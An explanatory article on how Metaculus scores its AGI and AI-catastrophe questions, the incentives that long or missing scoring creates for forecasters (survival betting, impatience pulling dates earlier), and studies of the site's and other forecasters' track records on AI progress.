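# Can Metaculus forecasts of AGI and AI catastrophe be trusted when accuracy is rewarded late or never?

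## What does Metaculus ask about AGI and AI catastrophe, and how does it score the answers?

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast events, from elections to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means an AI system as capable as a person across most kinds of thinking. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astronomer Greg Laughlin started it. Forecasters give a probability that something will happen or, if the answer is a date or a quantity, a probability distribution. Journalists and AI researchers often quote the site's AGI dates. Critics doubt that the dates deserve this attention, because the forecasters will learn how accurate they were very late or never.

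Metaculus collects probabilities directly from users and combines them, whereas in a prediction market people buy and sell shares in an outcome and the price serves as the forecast. Users stake nothing, and accurate forecasters earn mostly points, a place in a ranking and perhaps a medal, though certain tournaments offer cash prizes. Outsiders quote the Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. Because it is a median, a few extreme forecasts barely move it. The site hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens so that the earliest forecasts do not anchor later ones.

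### The AGI questions

The best-known question is "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" It opened in August 2020 and has drawn about 1,900 forecasters. The median forecast was very close to 15 April 2030 in February 2025, but had moved to June 2033 by October of that year. On 26 October 2026 Metaculus showed a median of 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the distribution running from March 2028 to October 2036. By 6 December the median had moved earlier, to 15 April 2030.

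For Metaculus's question, a single system must pass four tests to count as "general AI". The prediction market site Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, uses the same criteria and lists them. The first is a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the system and try hard to tell it from a human. The system must also be able to direct a robot in assembling a complicated model car from written instructions, score at least 75% on every subject and 90% on average in a broad set of exam questions, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. A system that outdid every living scientist but failed the Turing test would not resolve the question.

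An older question, open since January 2020, concerns "weakly general" AI. Its median forecast in late October 2026 was 3 September 2027. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) sets tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. They include an easier Turing test, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and an old Atari game.

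### The catastrophe questions

A user, will_aldred (2024), asked the most direct question about extinction, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* Its Community Prediction was 2% in October 2025 and 1% a year later. It had 168 forecasters, fewer than a tenth as many as the general AI question.

The Ragnarök series, a set of questions from 2018 and 2019, covers a longer period and splits the risk into steps. The first step is Tamay's (2018) question, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, whose full wording requires the fall to happen within a five-year period. The second, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, is whether such a catastrophe, if it happens, will be due to an AI failure. The third is whether an AI catastrophe, if it happens, will cut the population by 95% or more.

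| Question | Opened | Scheduled close | Community Prediction | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First general AI system | Aug 2020 | 2199, later 2080 | 15 Apr 2030 (Dec 2026) | 1,900 |
| First weakly general AI system | Jan 2020 | Jan 2200 | 3 Sep 2027 (Oct 2026) | 1,800 |
| Humans extinct five years after AGI | Jul 2024 | Jan 2036 | 1% (Oct 2026) | 168 |
| Population falls 10% within five years, by 2100 | Oct 2018 | Jan 2100 | 35% (Aug 2025) | 398 |
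| If a global catastrophe occurs, AI is the cause | Oct 2018 | Jan 2100 | 25% (Jun 2026) | 468 |
| If an AI catastrophe occurs, 95% or more die | Jan 2019 | Dec 2099 | 30% (Jun 2026) | 329 |

Multiplying the three Ragnarök figures gives about a 2.6% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills nearly everyone this century. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different months and different groups of people, and the product of medians need not equal the median of the product. It is close to the 2% that 76 forecasters gave in October 2025 on lbiii's (2024) question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, although that is a far more extreme outcome.

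The second and third Ragnarök questions are conditional. Under its general rule, Metaculus annuls a conditional question if the condition never comes true, and nobody gets a score. If the 35% figure is right, the question about AI as the cause has roughly a two-in-three chance of never being scored.

### From a probability to a score

Every Metaculus score is based on the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave it 100% scores 0. A lower probability scores below 0, and a probability of 0% would score minus infinity.

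Metaculus uses a logarithmic score because forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* demonstrates this with the question of whether a fair die will land on six, which has a true chance of about 17%. If the score were simply the probability given to the outcome, a forecaster who said 17% would average 0.72 over many rolls, while one who said 5% would average 0.80, so the rule would reward exaggeration. With the log score, 17% has the best average of the three forecasts compared, at −0.45, while 5% averages −0.54 and 30% about −0.5.

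In general, if a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and reports *p*, the expected log score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope with respect to *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only where *p* = *q*, so reporting *q* gives the highest expected score. Under the naive rule, the expected score is a straight line in *p*, so the best report is always 0% or 100%.

Log scores penalize misplaced certainty far more than they reward justified certainty. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not. Metaculus chose the rule partly for this sensitivity, explaining in its design notes that it wants to forecast consequential events with probabilities under 10% or over 90%. On yes-or-no questions, it accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, which keeps the penalties finite.

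Users see two rescaled versions of the log score:

- The Baseline score compares a forecast with ignorance. On a yes-or-no question it equals 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability given to the outcome, so 50% earns 0 and certainty would earn 100. The limits on probabilities hold it between −897 and +99.9. A forecaster who gives human extinction a 1% chance is in line for about +98.6 if humanity survives and −564 if it does not.
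- The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question. It is 100 times the gap between the forecaster's log score and the average log score of the others. The Peer scores on any one question add up to zero.

Metaculus scores a date question by the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the date when the event happened. A curve that peaks a year too early gets credit only for its height at the correct date. Baseline scores on such questions can range from −230 to +183, and the median score that users had earned by November 2023 was +14.

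### What happens to the score of a long question

A forecast stands until the user changes it, and the final score is an average over the time from the question's opening to its scheduled close. Time before a user's first forecast counts as zero, as does any time remaining when a question resolves early. Metaculus calls scoring this remaining time as zero "score truncation."

Truncation annoys forecasters who get a small score for being right, but it usefully discourages them from starting with a higher forecast than they believe. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the end. If the average covered only the days up to resolution, a forecaster could do well by starting near 100% and coming down later, because the early days would count heavily only if the answer was Yes.

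Suppose a ten-year question asks about a landing that has a 50% chance of happening at the end of the first year and otherwise won't happen at all. Without truncation, the first-year forecast makes up the entire score if the landing happens, but only a tenth of it if it doesn't. This distorts the forecast that maximizes the expected score in the first year to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%, although the true chance is 50%. With truncation, the first year counts for a tenth of the score in both cases, so the best forecast is 50%.

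Forecasters earn a small score when a question resolves long before its scheduled close, and for AGI the score would be very small. In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was still scheduled to close on 24 December 2199. Metaculus appears to have since moved the close to 2080. If general AI arrives in November 2030, the October median, the question will have been open for a little over ten years out of sixty, about a sixth of its scheduled life. A forecaster who averaged an excellent +90 over those ten years would end up with about +15, or +5 under the old closing date.

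This has already happened to another AI question. Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) concerned a programming contest for school students and was due to close at the end of 2079. It resolved to 3 February 2025, after about 4.2% of its scheduled life. The Community Prediction got a Baseline score of 4.2, which implies an average of about 100 while the question was live. That average is outstanding by the site's standards, but the forecast scored less than a third of what a median forecast on a date question scores.

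Truncation shrinks the scores of good and bad forecasts equally, so it does not bias anyone's answer in either direction. But it leaves users few points to gain or lose on each question, and an hour spent almost anywhere else on the site will earn them more.

### Whether these questions count toward a medal

Metaculus awards medals to the top 5% of users in a ranking, with gold for the top 1%. Accuracy rankings cover fixed periods of "1, 2, 5, 10… years", according to its *Medals FAQ*. Each question belongs to the shortest period that contains both its opening and its scheduled close. It stays there even if it resolves early, because otherwise optimists would lead the rankings for years before their failures were counted. Scores are truncated for much the same reason.

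In theory, questions this long can enter a ranking if the ellipsis in the list of ranking periods includes long enough periods. The general AI question would need a period running from 2020 to at least 2080. If it resolved in 2030, a correct forecast would count toward a medal that the site could not finally award until at least 2080. The extinction question runs from July 2024 to January 2036, more than eleven years, so it is also slightly too long for a ten-year period.

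Metaculus may also stop using its current scores and medals. It introduced them in November 2023, when the general AI question was three years old. People who forecast on that question in 2020 earned "Metaculus points", which the site now describes as obsolete.

### Who decides that AGI has arrived

Forecasters on these questions also have to predict how the question will be judged. The general AI question can resolve through a public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author picks. The weakly general question has a similar panel for contested cases. Metaculus can resolve a question as Ambiguous if the facts stay unclear, or annul it if the wording turns out to be defective, and in either case nobody gets a score.

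There is some precedent for this risk. The weakly general question requires a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize", a reference to an annual chatbot contest last held in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as Ambiguous. This is a weak precedent, because only five people had forecast on that question and the weakly general question requires a test of that type, not the medal itself. The weakly general criteria also refer to Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which had 791 forecasters. In December 2024, that question had closed with the Community Prediction at 60% but had not yet been resolved.

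The weakly general forecast may reflect this uncertainty. On 26 October 2026, a quarter of its probability was on dates before 23 September 2026, although the question was still open. Stale forecasts probably account for some of this. But questions of this kind resolve to the date a system met the criteria, which can be earlier than the ruling, so some of it may come from people who think a qualifying system already exists and the judges have yet to confirm it.

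## Does late or missing scoring reward a wrong forecast?

In a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Linch, then one of the most active forecasters on Metaculus, listed reasons to distrust the site's estimates of existential risk (human extinction or something about as bad). *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* later repeated the list. Linch wrote that nobody had an incentive to do well on these questions and that the feedback was "horrible". Some users joked about giving extinction a low probability because they would get no score if everyone died, and Linch hoped they were only joking. Linch also thought people's probabilities on the subject were badly calibrated, and said that one of Linch's own comments had arguably moved the community's estimate by about 10%.

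The joke came up again in February 2021, in the comments on Tamay's *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2021), a summary of the Ragnarök forecasts. Linch quoted a user's advice to "assign the lowest possible probability" on a question by jzima (2017), *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which had about 1,700 forecasters and a Community Prediction of 1% in November 2025. The user reasoned that the forecaster would collect as many points as possible if humanity survived, and that nobody would care about the score if it didn't. The user called this "pseudo humorous", but Linch suspected that some forecasters took it seriously and told readers to rely more on other sources. Linch saw some merit in the counterargument that people can see Metaculus's errors because it publishes its numbers, while other sources may have larger errors that nobody notices.

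### Effort, honesty and feedback

These complaints contain three separate claims: forecasters have little reason to work hard on such questions, they have a reason to report something other than what they believe, and they get no feedback to learn from. Only misreporting would make the forecasts wrong in a predictable direction, since lazy or untrained forecasters could err either way.

The easiest claim to support is that late scoring weakens the incentive to put effort into a forecast. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe, but it can still reward research very little. Suppose that careful reading would change a forecaster's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 from 5% to 10%, and that 10% is correct. The change gains 100 Baseline points if the catastrophe happens and loses about 8 if it doesn't, for an average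 gain of about 3 points. The reading may take weeks, and Metaculus would usually not award the points until 2100.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Mantic Monday* (2021), described a related problem with the points Metaculus then used. A user who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would earn more than one who spent an hour researching a single question. Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre defended the system as a way to attract many forecasts. Users who only wanted points did best by copying the existing forecast, which left it unchanged. Metaculus has since replaced those points but acknowledges that copying the Community Prediction still earns decent scores. Copying does little harm to a median, but it means the 1,900 people who have forecast on general AI may represent far fewer independent judgments.

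Prediction markets partly get around the long wait by letting traders sell before a question resolves. In Alexander's example, a trader buys a share in a hundred-year climate question for 50 cents and sells it ten years later for 80 cents, after evidence has raised the price. This works only if evidence arrives gradually. Metaculus users can't cash out this way when the Community Prediction moves toward their own forecast.

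The lack of feedback affects even forecasters who are honest, hard-working and indifferent to points. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) called forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, where feedback on accuracy is slow. Forecasters need to see the outcomes of several hundred of their 1% forecasts to know whether those forecasts are any good. An extinction question gives them only one outcome, which they can see only if extinction doesn't happen.

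### The case for betting on survival

Suppose that a forecaster believes a catastrophe has probability *p* and reports *q*. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, they value their score in full. If it does, they value it at only a fraction *s* of the usual amount, because they may be dead or have more urgent worries. Under the log score, the value they expect is

*sp* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

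The slope of this expression with respect to *q* is *sp*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). Setting it to zero gives the best report:

*q* = *sp* / (*sp* + 1 − *p*).

The forecaster multiplies the odds they believe in by *s*. Someone who believes 10% and has *s* = 0.5 does best by reporting about 5.3%. With *s* = 0.1 the best report is about 1.1%. With *s* = 0 it is zero, but the lowest forecast the site allows is 0.1%. So the joke is mathematically correct for anyone who cares only about points. This incentive also makes a low forecast hard to interpret, since a reported 1% could be an honest 1% or the strategic report of someone who believes 9% and has *s* = 0.1.

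The same reasoning applies to prediction markets, as *prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* explains. If everyone dies, nobody collects or pays, so extinction in effect cancels all bets. The post gives the example of a market on whether a die will land on 4, 5 or 6, where a roll of 1 cancels the bets. The chance of a 4, 5 or 6 is 50%, so a share that pays $1 should cost 50 cents, but it is worth 60 cents because the chance is 60% once a 1 is ruled out. The post concludes that prices will understate the chance of events that tend to go with extinction, though only slightly in markets that close within a year.

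Metaculus users do not seem to be following the joke in large numbers. In October 2026, the Community Prediction on extinction within five years of AGI was 1%, ten times the lowest forecast allowed. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so about half of the weighted forecasts must have been roughly 1% or higher. People with an *s* between 0 and 1 could still be shading their forecasts more mildly. The 1% on jzima's question is weaker evidence because the site did not accept forecasts below 1% in 2020, and some forecasts from then may still be standing.

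### How much a forecaster could gain

If humanity survives, a forecaster who believes the chance of catastrophe is 10% but reports the minimum forecast, 0.1%, gets a Baseline score of +99.9 instead of about +85. The extra 15 points are a little less than the +17 that Metaculus gives as the median score on a yes-or-no question. If the catastrophe happens, the score is −897 instead of −232. A forecaster who cared equally about both outcomes would lose about 53 points on average by reporting 0.1%. Reporting 0.1% is better than reporting 10% only for people who value a score after the catastrophe at less than about a fifth of its normal value.

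On jzima's question, the 15 points would arrive in January 2100. Pablo, another commenter on Tamay's post, argued that by then the forecaster will almost certainly be dead, Metaculus will be gone, or the points will have lost their value. Even the slightest concern for accuracy should outweigh so small a benefit. When someone objected that "virtually certain" was a bit strong, Pablo offered some numbers:

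- a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists in 2100
- a 1% chance that the user is alive
- a 15% chance that a living user, on a surviving site, still cares.

These multiply to about one in 11,000, which Pablo gave as "one in 10k". At those odds, 15 points in 2100 are worth about a thousandth of a point today.

Linch replied that users have a somewhat better chance of being alive than that. This is surely true of younger users, since someone who was 20 in 2021 would be 99 in 2100. Pablo also multiplied the three chances as if they were independent, which they may not be. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too low, the prize is still only about a seventh of a point.

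Pablo's reply seems right, but it addresses only the charge of dishonesty. The reward for careful research shrinks by a similar factor, so the 3 points for correcting a forecast from 5% to 10% also become practically worthless. People will therefore choose what to report for other reasons. One is a wish to be accurate, but some forecasters may want to alarm the public or look level-headed.

Pablo also conceded that the case for betting on survival "may have some force" on shorter-horizon questions. Pablo was unsure whether to discuss this publicly, because that might teach others the strategy or make it seem already common. As a remedy, Pablo suggested a social norm that people should feel bad about putting points ahead of accuracy on important questions.

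The question on extinction within five years of AGI closes sooner, in January 2036, so if humanity survives, most of its forecasters will probably be alive to see their scores. The more likely they think extinction is, the more they gain in that case by reporting a very low probability. Someone who believes the probability is 1% gains only 1.3 points by reporting 0.1%, while someone who believes it is 50% gains about 100.

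### Why impatience pulls AGI dates earlier

AGI dates raise a different problem, because a forecast is scored soon if AGI comes soon and much later if it doesn't. People usually value rewards less the later they come. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) showed in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that this gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate the chance of an early event.

The paper's example is a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the first game. Alice can win the series in the second game or the third, but Bob can win only in the third. An impatient forecaster who is asked whether Alice will win gives extra weight to the outcome that can resolve early, and so does best by reporting a probability higher than their real estimate. The same forecaster does best by reporting too low a probability if the question is whether Bob will win. The question about Alice is a can-happen-early question,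 meaning it can resolve Yes at any time but No only at its deadline.

For a question about dates, let *f*(*t*) be the forecaster's honest probability curve. If they discount at a rate *r* per year, a score that arrives after *t* years counts e^(−*rt*) times as much as an immediate one. Their best report is then proportional to e^(−*rt*) *f*(*t*), which is the honest curve shrunk more at later dates and rescaled to total 100%. Hoga and Lehmann proved this for a score that compares cumulative probabilities. They also cite an earlier result that covers every strictly proper score, including the log score, when the date has a smooth probability curve.

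Their simplest example is a forecaster who thinks the event is equally likely at any time over the next *T* years. The honest chance that it happens within *t* years is *t*/*T*, but the best report is

*G*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*rt*)) / (1 − e^(−*rT*)).

The general AI question appears to have about 54 years left before its scheduled close in 2080. With *T* = 54, the effect is large:

| Discount rate per year | Best report for AGI within 10 years | Median of the best report |
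|---|---|---|
| 0% (honest) | 18.5% | 27 years |
| 2% | 27% | 20 years |
| 5% | 42% | 13 years |
| 10% | 63% | 7 years |

This example probably exaggerates the problem, because few people's beliefs are so spread out. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, discounting at a yearly rate *r* moves the curve earlier by *r*σ² years. At 5% a year, the shift is 1.25 years if σ is 5 years, and 5 years if σ is 10 years. The middle half of the Metaculus forecast in October 2026 spanned about eight and a half years. A bell curve that wide would shift by about two years if everyone discounted at 5% and acted on it fully. The real curve has a long late tail, so the shift could be larger.

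Truncation does not remove this pull, because it doesn't change when the score arrives. Without discounting, truncation made the honest 50% the best first-year forecast in the earlier Moon example. But Metaculus awards the score after one year if the landing happens and after ten if it doesn't. At a discount rate of 5%, those scores are worth 95% and 61% of their face value, so the best forecast becomes 0.95/(0.95 + 0.61), or about 61%. The pull doesn't affect someone who cares only about medals, because the ranking periods end on fixed dates.

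The possible reward is small here too, since truncation leaves even an excellent forecast of general AI with a score of only about +15. Reputation outside Metaculus may matter more. Hoga and Lehmann note that people notice a successful short-term prediction immediately, even without a formal score. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 could look brilliant in four years, while someone who predicts 2060 must wait decades. But the public can also notice when 2030 passes without AGI, whereas Metaculus would not score the failed forecast until the question resolved.

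### Forecasters who expect AGI to make scores worthless

Some forecasters have the opposite incentive. If they expect AGI to kill them, or to change the world so much that nobody cares about Metaculus points, a score that arrives with AGI is worth little to them. Their best strategy is to give more weight to outcomes in which their points keep their value.

If AGI would reduce the value of points by the same fraction whenever it came, forecasters would do best to move some probability to "not before the deadline" and keep the relative chances of earlier dates unchanged. For example, a forecaster who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2080, and thinks it would halve the value of points, does best by reporting 67%.

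The best dates to report are later if the forecaster thinks early AGI is more dangerous than late AGI. In the uniform example, suppose points are worth half as much after AGI in the next ten years as after a later arrival. Without discounting, the best probability to report for the next ten years falls from the honest 18.5% to about 10%. With discounting at 5%, it falls from 42% to 27%, which is still above the honest figure. The effects of discounting and the greater danger of early AGI cancel for the ten-year probability if points after early AGI are worth about 31% as much as points after later AGI.

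This opposite pull also depends on how quickly AGI would make the points worthless. *prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* illustrates this with a bet on whether a president will press a button that launches nuclear weapons three weeks later. The bet pays out before the launch, so the loser still has to pay. The general AI question could likewise resolve on a public demonstration, months or years before any catastrophe. A forecaster who expects such a delay has little reason to report late dates, unless the prospect of disaster alone makes the points worthless to them.

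### What the theory implies about the direction of error

For human extinction, missing scores can only push forecasts down, and only by a tiny amount on questions that close in 2100. For a catastrophe with survivors, such as the 10% fall in population in the Ragnarök series, the direction is unclear. Survivors might not care about points, which would favor a low forecast. But the question can resolve Yes early and can resolve No only in 2100, so impatience favors a high forecast, and the effect could be very large. Suppose someone believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100, and discounts at 5% a year. If they would value their points as usual after the catastrophe, they do best by reporting 54%. Hoga and Lehmann also discuss the "forecaster's dilemma", a term for the outsized attention that forecasts get after an extreme event. A forecaster who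 hopes to be famous for having warned of a disaster has an *s* above 1, and so has a reason to report too high a probability.

Discounting alone always favors reporting earlier AGI dates, and it probably affects more people than the expectation that AGI will make points worthless. But the net error in the Community Prediction depends on how many forecasters respond to each incentive, and by how much. Hoga and Lehmann found that Metaculus forecasts were too high on questions about events that can happen early, but most of the forecasts they studied looked less than a year ahead, and they did not estimate a discount rate. They expect the effect to grow with the horizon, but they also expect forecasters to distort their reports less than the formula implies, because people like to be honest and may not understand the scoring.

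The median gives some protection if only a minority of forecasters misreport. If a random tenth of them all moved to the lowest allowed probability, the median would fall only to the 44th percentile of the honest forecasts. The median protects much less if most forecasters shift their answers slightly in the same direction, as they might if impatience is common.

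## Does the track record answer the objection?

Metaculus's published track record provides little evidence about questions as long as those on AGI, because in 2023 about four in five of the resolved questions had been open for less than a year. The record does show mostly good calibration, meaning that events given a 25% chance happen about 25% of the time. The usual defense of Metaculus is that late scoring can't have done much harm if its forecasts have turned out this well.

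The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table shows the Community Prediction's average Brier score in 2023 at different times before yes-or-no questions resolved.

| Time before resolution | All questions | Number | AI questions | Number |
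|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 | 1,710 | 0.198 | 46 |
| 1 month | 0.112 | 1,463 | 0.205 | 40 |
| 6 months | 0.127 | 777 | 0.240 | 21 |
| 1 year | 0.145 | 334 | 0.254 | 13 |
| 3 years | 0.133 | 57 | 0.292 | 1 |
| 5 years | 0.278 | 8 | none | 0 |

The Community Prediction could be checked five years ahead on only eight questions, and on those it did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Eight questions prove very little, and each row covers a different set of questions, so the table doesn't show how fast accuracy falls as the forecast horizon grows. The impressive numbers in the table come from forecasts made shortly before the answer was known.

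In an earlier sample of 798 resolved questions, forecasts less than a year ahead were very well calibrated, but at longer horizons events happened less often than the Community Prediction implied. Impatient forecasters would produce this pattern, but so would honest ones who overestimate how likely events are.

### Are forecasts too high when an event can happen early?

Hoga and Lehmann tried to separate impatience from other causes. They took 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, up to August 2024, and sorted them by hand. Of these, 775 had a fixed date, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 could resolve Yes early, such as whether Ukraine would sever the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024. A further 197 could resolve No early but Yes only at the end, and 235 were ambiguous. If impatience matters, forecasts should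 be too high on the questions that could resolve Yes early and about right on those with a fixed date.

The raw data fit this prediction. When forecasters gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on questions where it could happen early.

The gap could have arisen because different people choose different kinds of question. Hoga and Lehmann therefore compared each of 202 active forecasters' forecasts on one kind with the same person's forecasts on the other. For each kind, every forecaster had made at least 80 forecasts on at least 40 different questions. Topics also differed, with elections making up 25% of the forecasts on fixed-date questions but only 3% of the others. To correct for this, Hoga and Lehmann gave more weight to forecasts on topics that were rare for that kind of question, so that both kinds had a similar mix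 of topics.

The gap remained after both corrections. For events that happened 30% of the time, forecasts averaged 32.9% if the dates were fixed and 36.4% if the events could happen early. For events that happened 70% of the time, the averages were about 70% and 79%.

Showing that impatience caused the gap is harder. Hoga and Lehmann concede that they can't distinguish it from a cognitive bias closely tied to questions about events that can happen early. Their main argument for incentives comes from the 197 reverse cases, which can resolve No early. For example, a question on whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup could resolve No as soon as the team was knocked out, so an impatient forecaster should forecast too low. Forecasts on these questions were lower than on fixed-date questions, though the pattern was less clear. Hoga and Lehmann find it implausible that a cognitive bias would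 change direction between the two types of question.

This argument is weaker than it looks because the reverse cases are about different events, mostly sports and other competitions, where people may make different mistakes for unrelated reasons. A cleaner experiment would ask some forecasters whether an event will happen by a deadline and others whether it won't.

The size of the gap is also hard to explain with the theory alone. The forecasts in the data had an average horizon of 227 days and a median of 118. Suppose a question has 227 days left and a Yes is equally likely to come on any of them. A forecaster who discounts at 5% a year would then raise an honest forecast of 32.9% only to about 33.2%. Reaching 36.4% would take a discount rate of almost 50% a year, or more than 90% if the question has 118 days left. People may be that impatient about reputation, but some of the gap probably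 comes from a tendency to expect things to happen.

Another result fits impatience better. For events that happened half the time, the estimates imply a gap of 5.7 percentage points when the analysis includes only each person's first forecast on a question, and 3.4 points when it includes only the last, made closer to the resolution. But first forecasts also rest on less information, which could make any bias larger.

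Hoga and Lehmann found that Metaculus users gave too high a probability to events that could happen early. It is much less clear how far this applies to AGI. They warn that the effect they measured is not a useful guide to its size in other settings, and AI accounted for only 2% of the forecasts on fixed-date questions and 3% of those on questions about events that could happen early.

### The record on AI questions up to 2023

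Most studies of Metaculus's own AI forecasts are now several years old. By July 2021, the site had resolved 41 yes-or-no questions on whether some development in AI would happen by a given date, all less than a year ahead. The forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. Under those forecasts, a count that low would have had a probability of about 2.5% if the questions were independent. But a slow year for AI affects many questions at once, so this is only weak evidence that the forecasters expected too much progress.

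In 2023 Metaculus and a critic disagreed about whether its AI forecasts were any good. The critic had noted that the Community Prediction's Brier score (lower is better) on one set of AI questions was 0.237, close to the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. Metaculus rejected the description "near chance" and replied with an analysis of all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, on which the score was 0.207. It added that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on average on questions whose true probability is between 30% and 70%. In a simulation that assumed the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

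The Community Prediction did better on 88 AI questions about dates and quantities. Metaculus scored these by averaging the Brier score over every possible cutoff, such as "before 2025" or "before 2026". The Community Prediction scored 0.096, while treating all answers in the allowed range as equally likely would have scored 0.172.

Metaculus was judging its own product, but it was right that the forecasts contained real information. However, they contained little on the yes-or-no questions. In a smaller sample of AI questions, about 37% had resolved Yes, and someone who knew only that and forecast 37% every time would have scored 0.232. Metaculus also acknowledged that a good record across AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one. Its 64 questions ranged from chip exports to company strategy.

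Prize money did not obviously improve accuracy in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress commissioned by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In 2023, Open Philanthropy researcher Javier Prieto analyzed the 69 of its 111 questions that had resolved. He used the Metaculus Prediction, an aggregate that gives more weight to users with good records. About 70% of the forecasts beat a uniform guess, but the average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site. Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance". A Metaculus employee objected that many of these questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site and makes the comparison harsh.

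Prieto found no overall bias toward fast or slow progress, but only because two errors canceled out. Forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Forecasts with horizons of around two years were not clearly less accurate than those under one year, which is mildly reassuring.

One of the AGI forecasts can also be compared with what has happened since. In July 2023, as The Decoder reported, the median date for weakly general AI was January 2026. About a year earlier it had been October 2042. The question was still open in October 2026. Missing a median proves little, since forecasters expect the event to come later than their median half the time. But these two medians are almost 17 years apart, so at least one of them was wrong by more than eight years.

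### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence from other panels shows that forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by several groups. The general public and superforecasters (people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term questions) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

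Todd predicted faster AI progress than most, but still underestimated it. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

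Alexander (2026) also argues, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, even though AI systems now match or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. In the summer of 2026, these forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think there is a problem. A single 5% event is weak evidence against the forecasters, since one in twenty such events should happen, but repeated misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance.

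Some forecasters did not consistently underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were a little too optimistic about a software benchmark and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity one. They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualized revenue, about half the actual $30.4 billion, but they overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

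This record is compatible with the idea that impatience pulls AGI dates earlier, though it seems to contradict it. On most of these questions, forecasters predicted a value on a fixed date, such as a benchmark score at the end of the year, so they gained nothing by favoring an early outcome. Impatience also affects the date forecasters report rather than the date they believe, so a reported date can be pulled earlier and still be too late. If AGI came in 2030, a forecaster who expected it in 2045 but reported 2040 would still be ten years late.

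The two errors may offset each other. Hoga and Lehmann point out that impatience need not make forecasts less accurate if it happens to cancel another bias, so Metaculus's AGI dates might, by luck, be more accurate than honest ones would have been. Fast benchmark gains don't show that the dates are too late, because the general AI question also includes robotics and Turing tests, where progress may be slower than in mathematics.

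### Does accuracy now tell us whom to believe about later risks?

If people who forecast the near future well also agreed about the distant future, their views would deserve extra weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) checked whether they do. In 2022, the institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about both near-term events and the risk of human extinction. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

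The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most and least accurate forecasters had similar views on catastrophe by 2100. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but the experts were less wrong about AI. On average, they gave a 24.6% probability to the results that AI achieved on four tests, while the superforecasters gave 9.7%.

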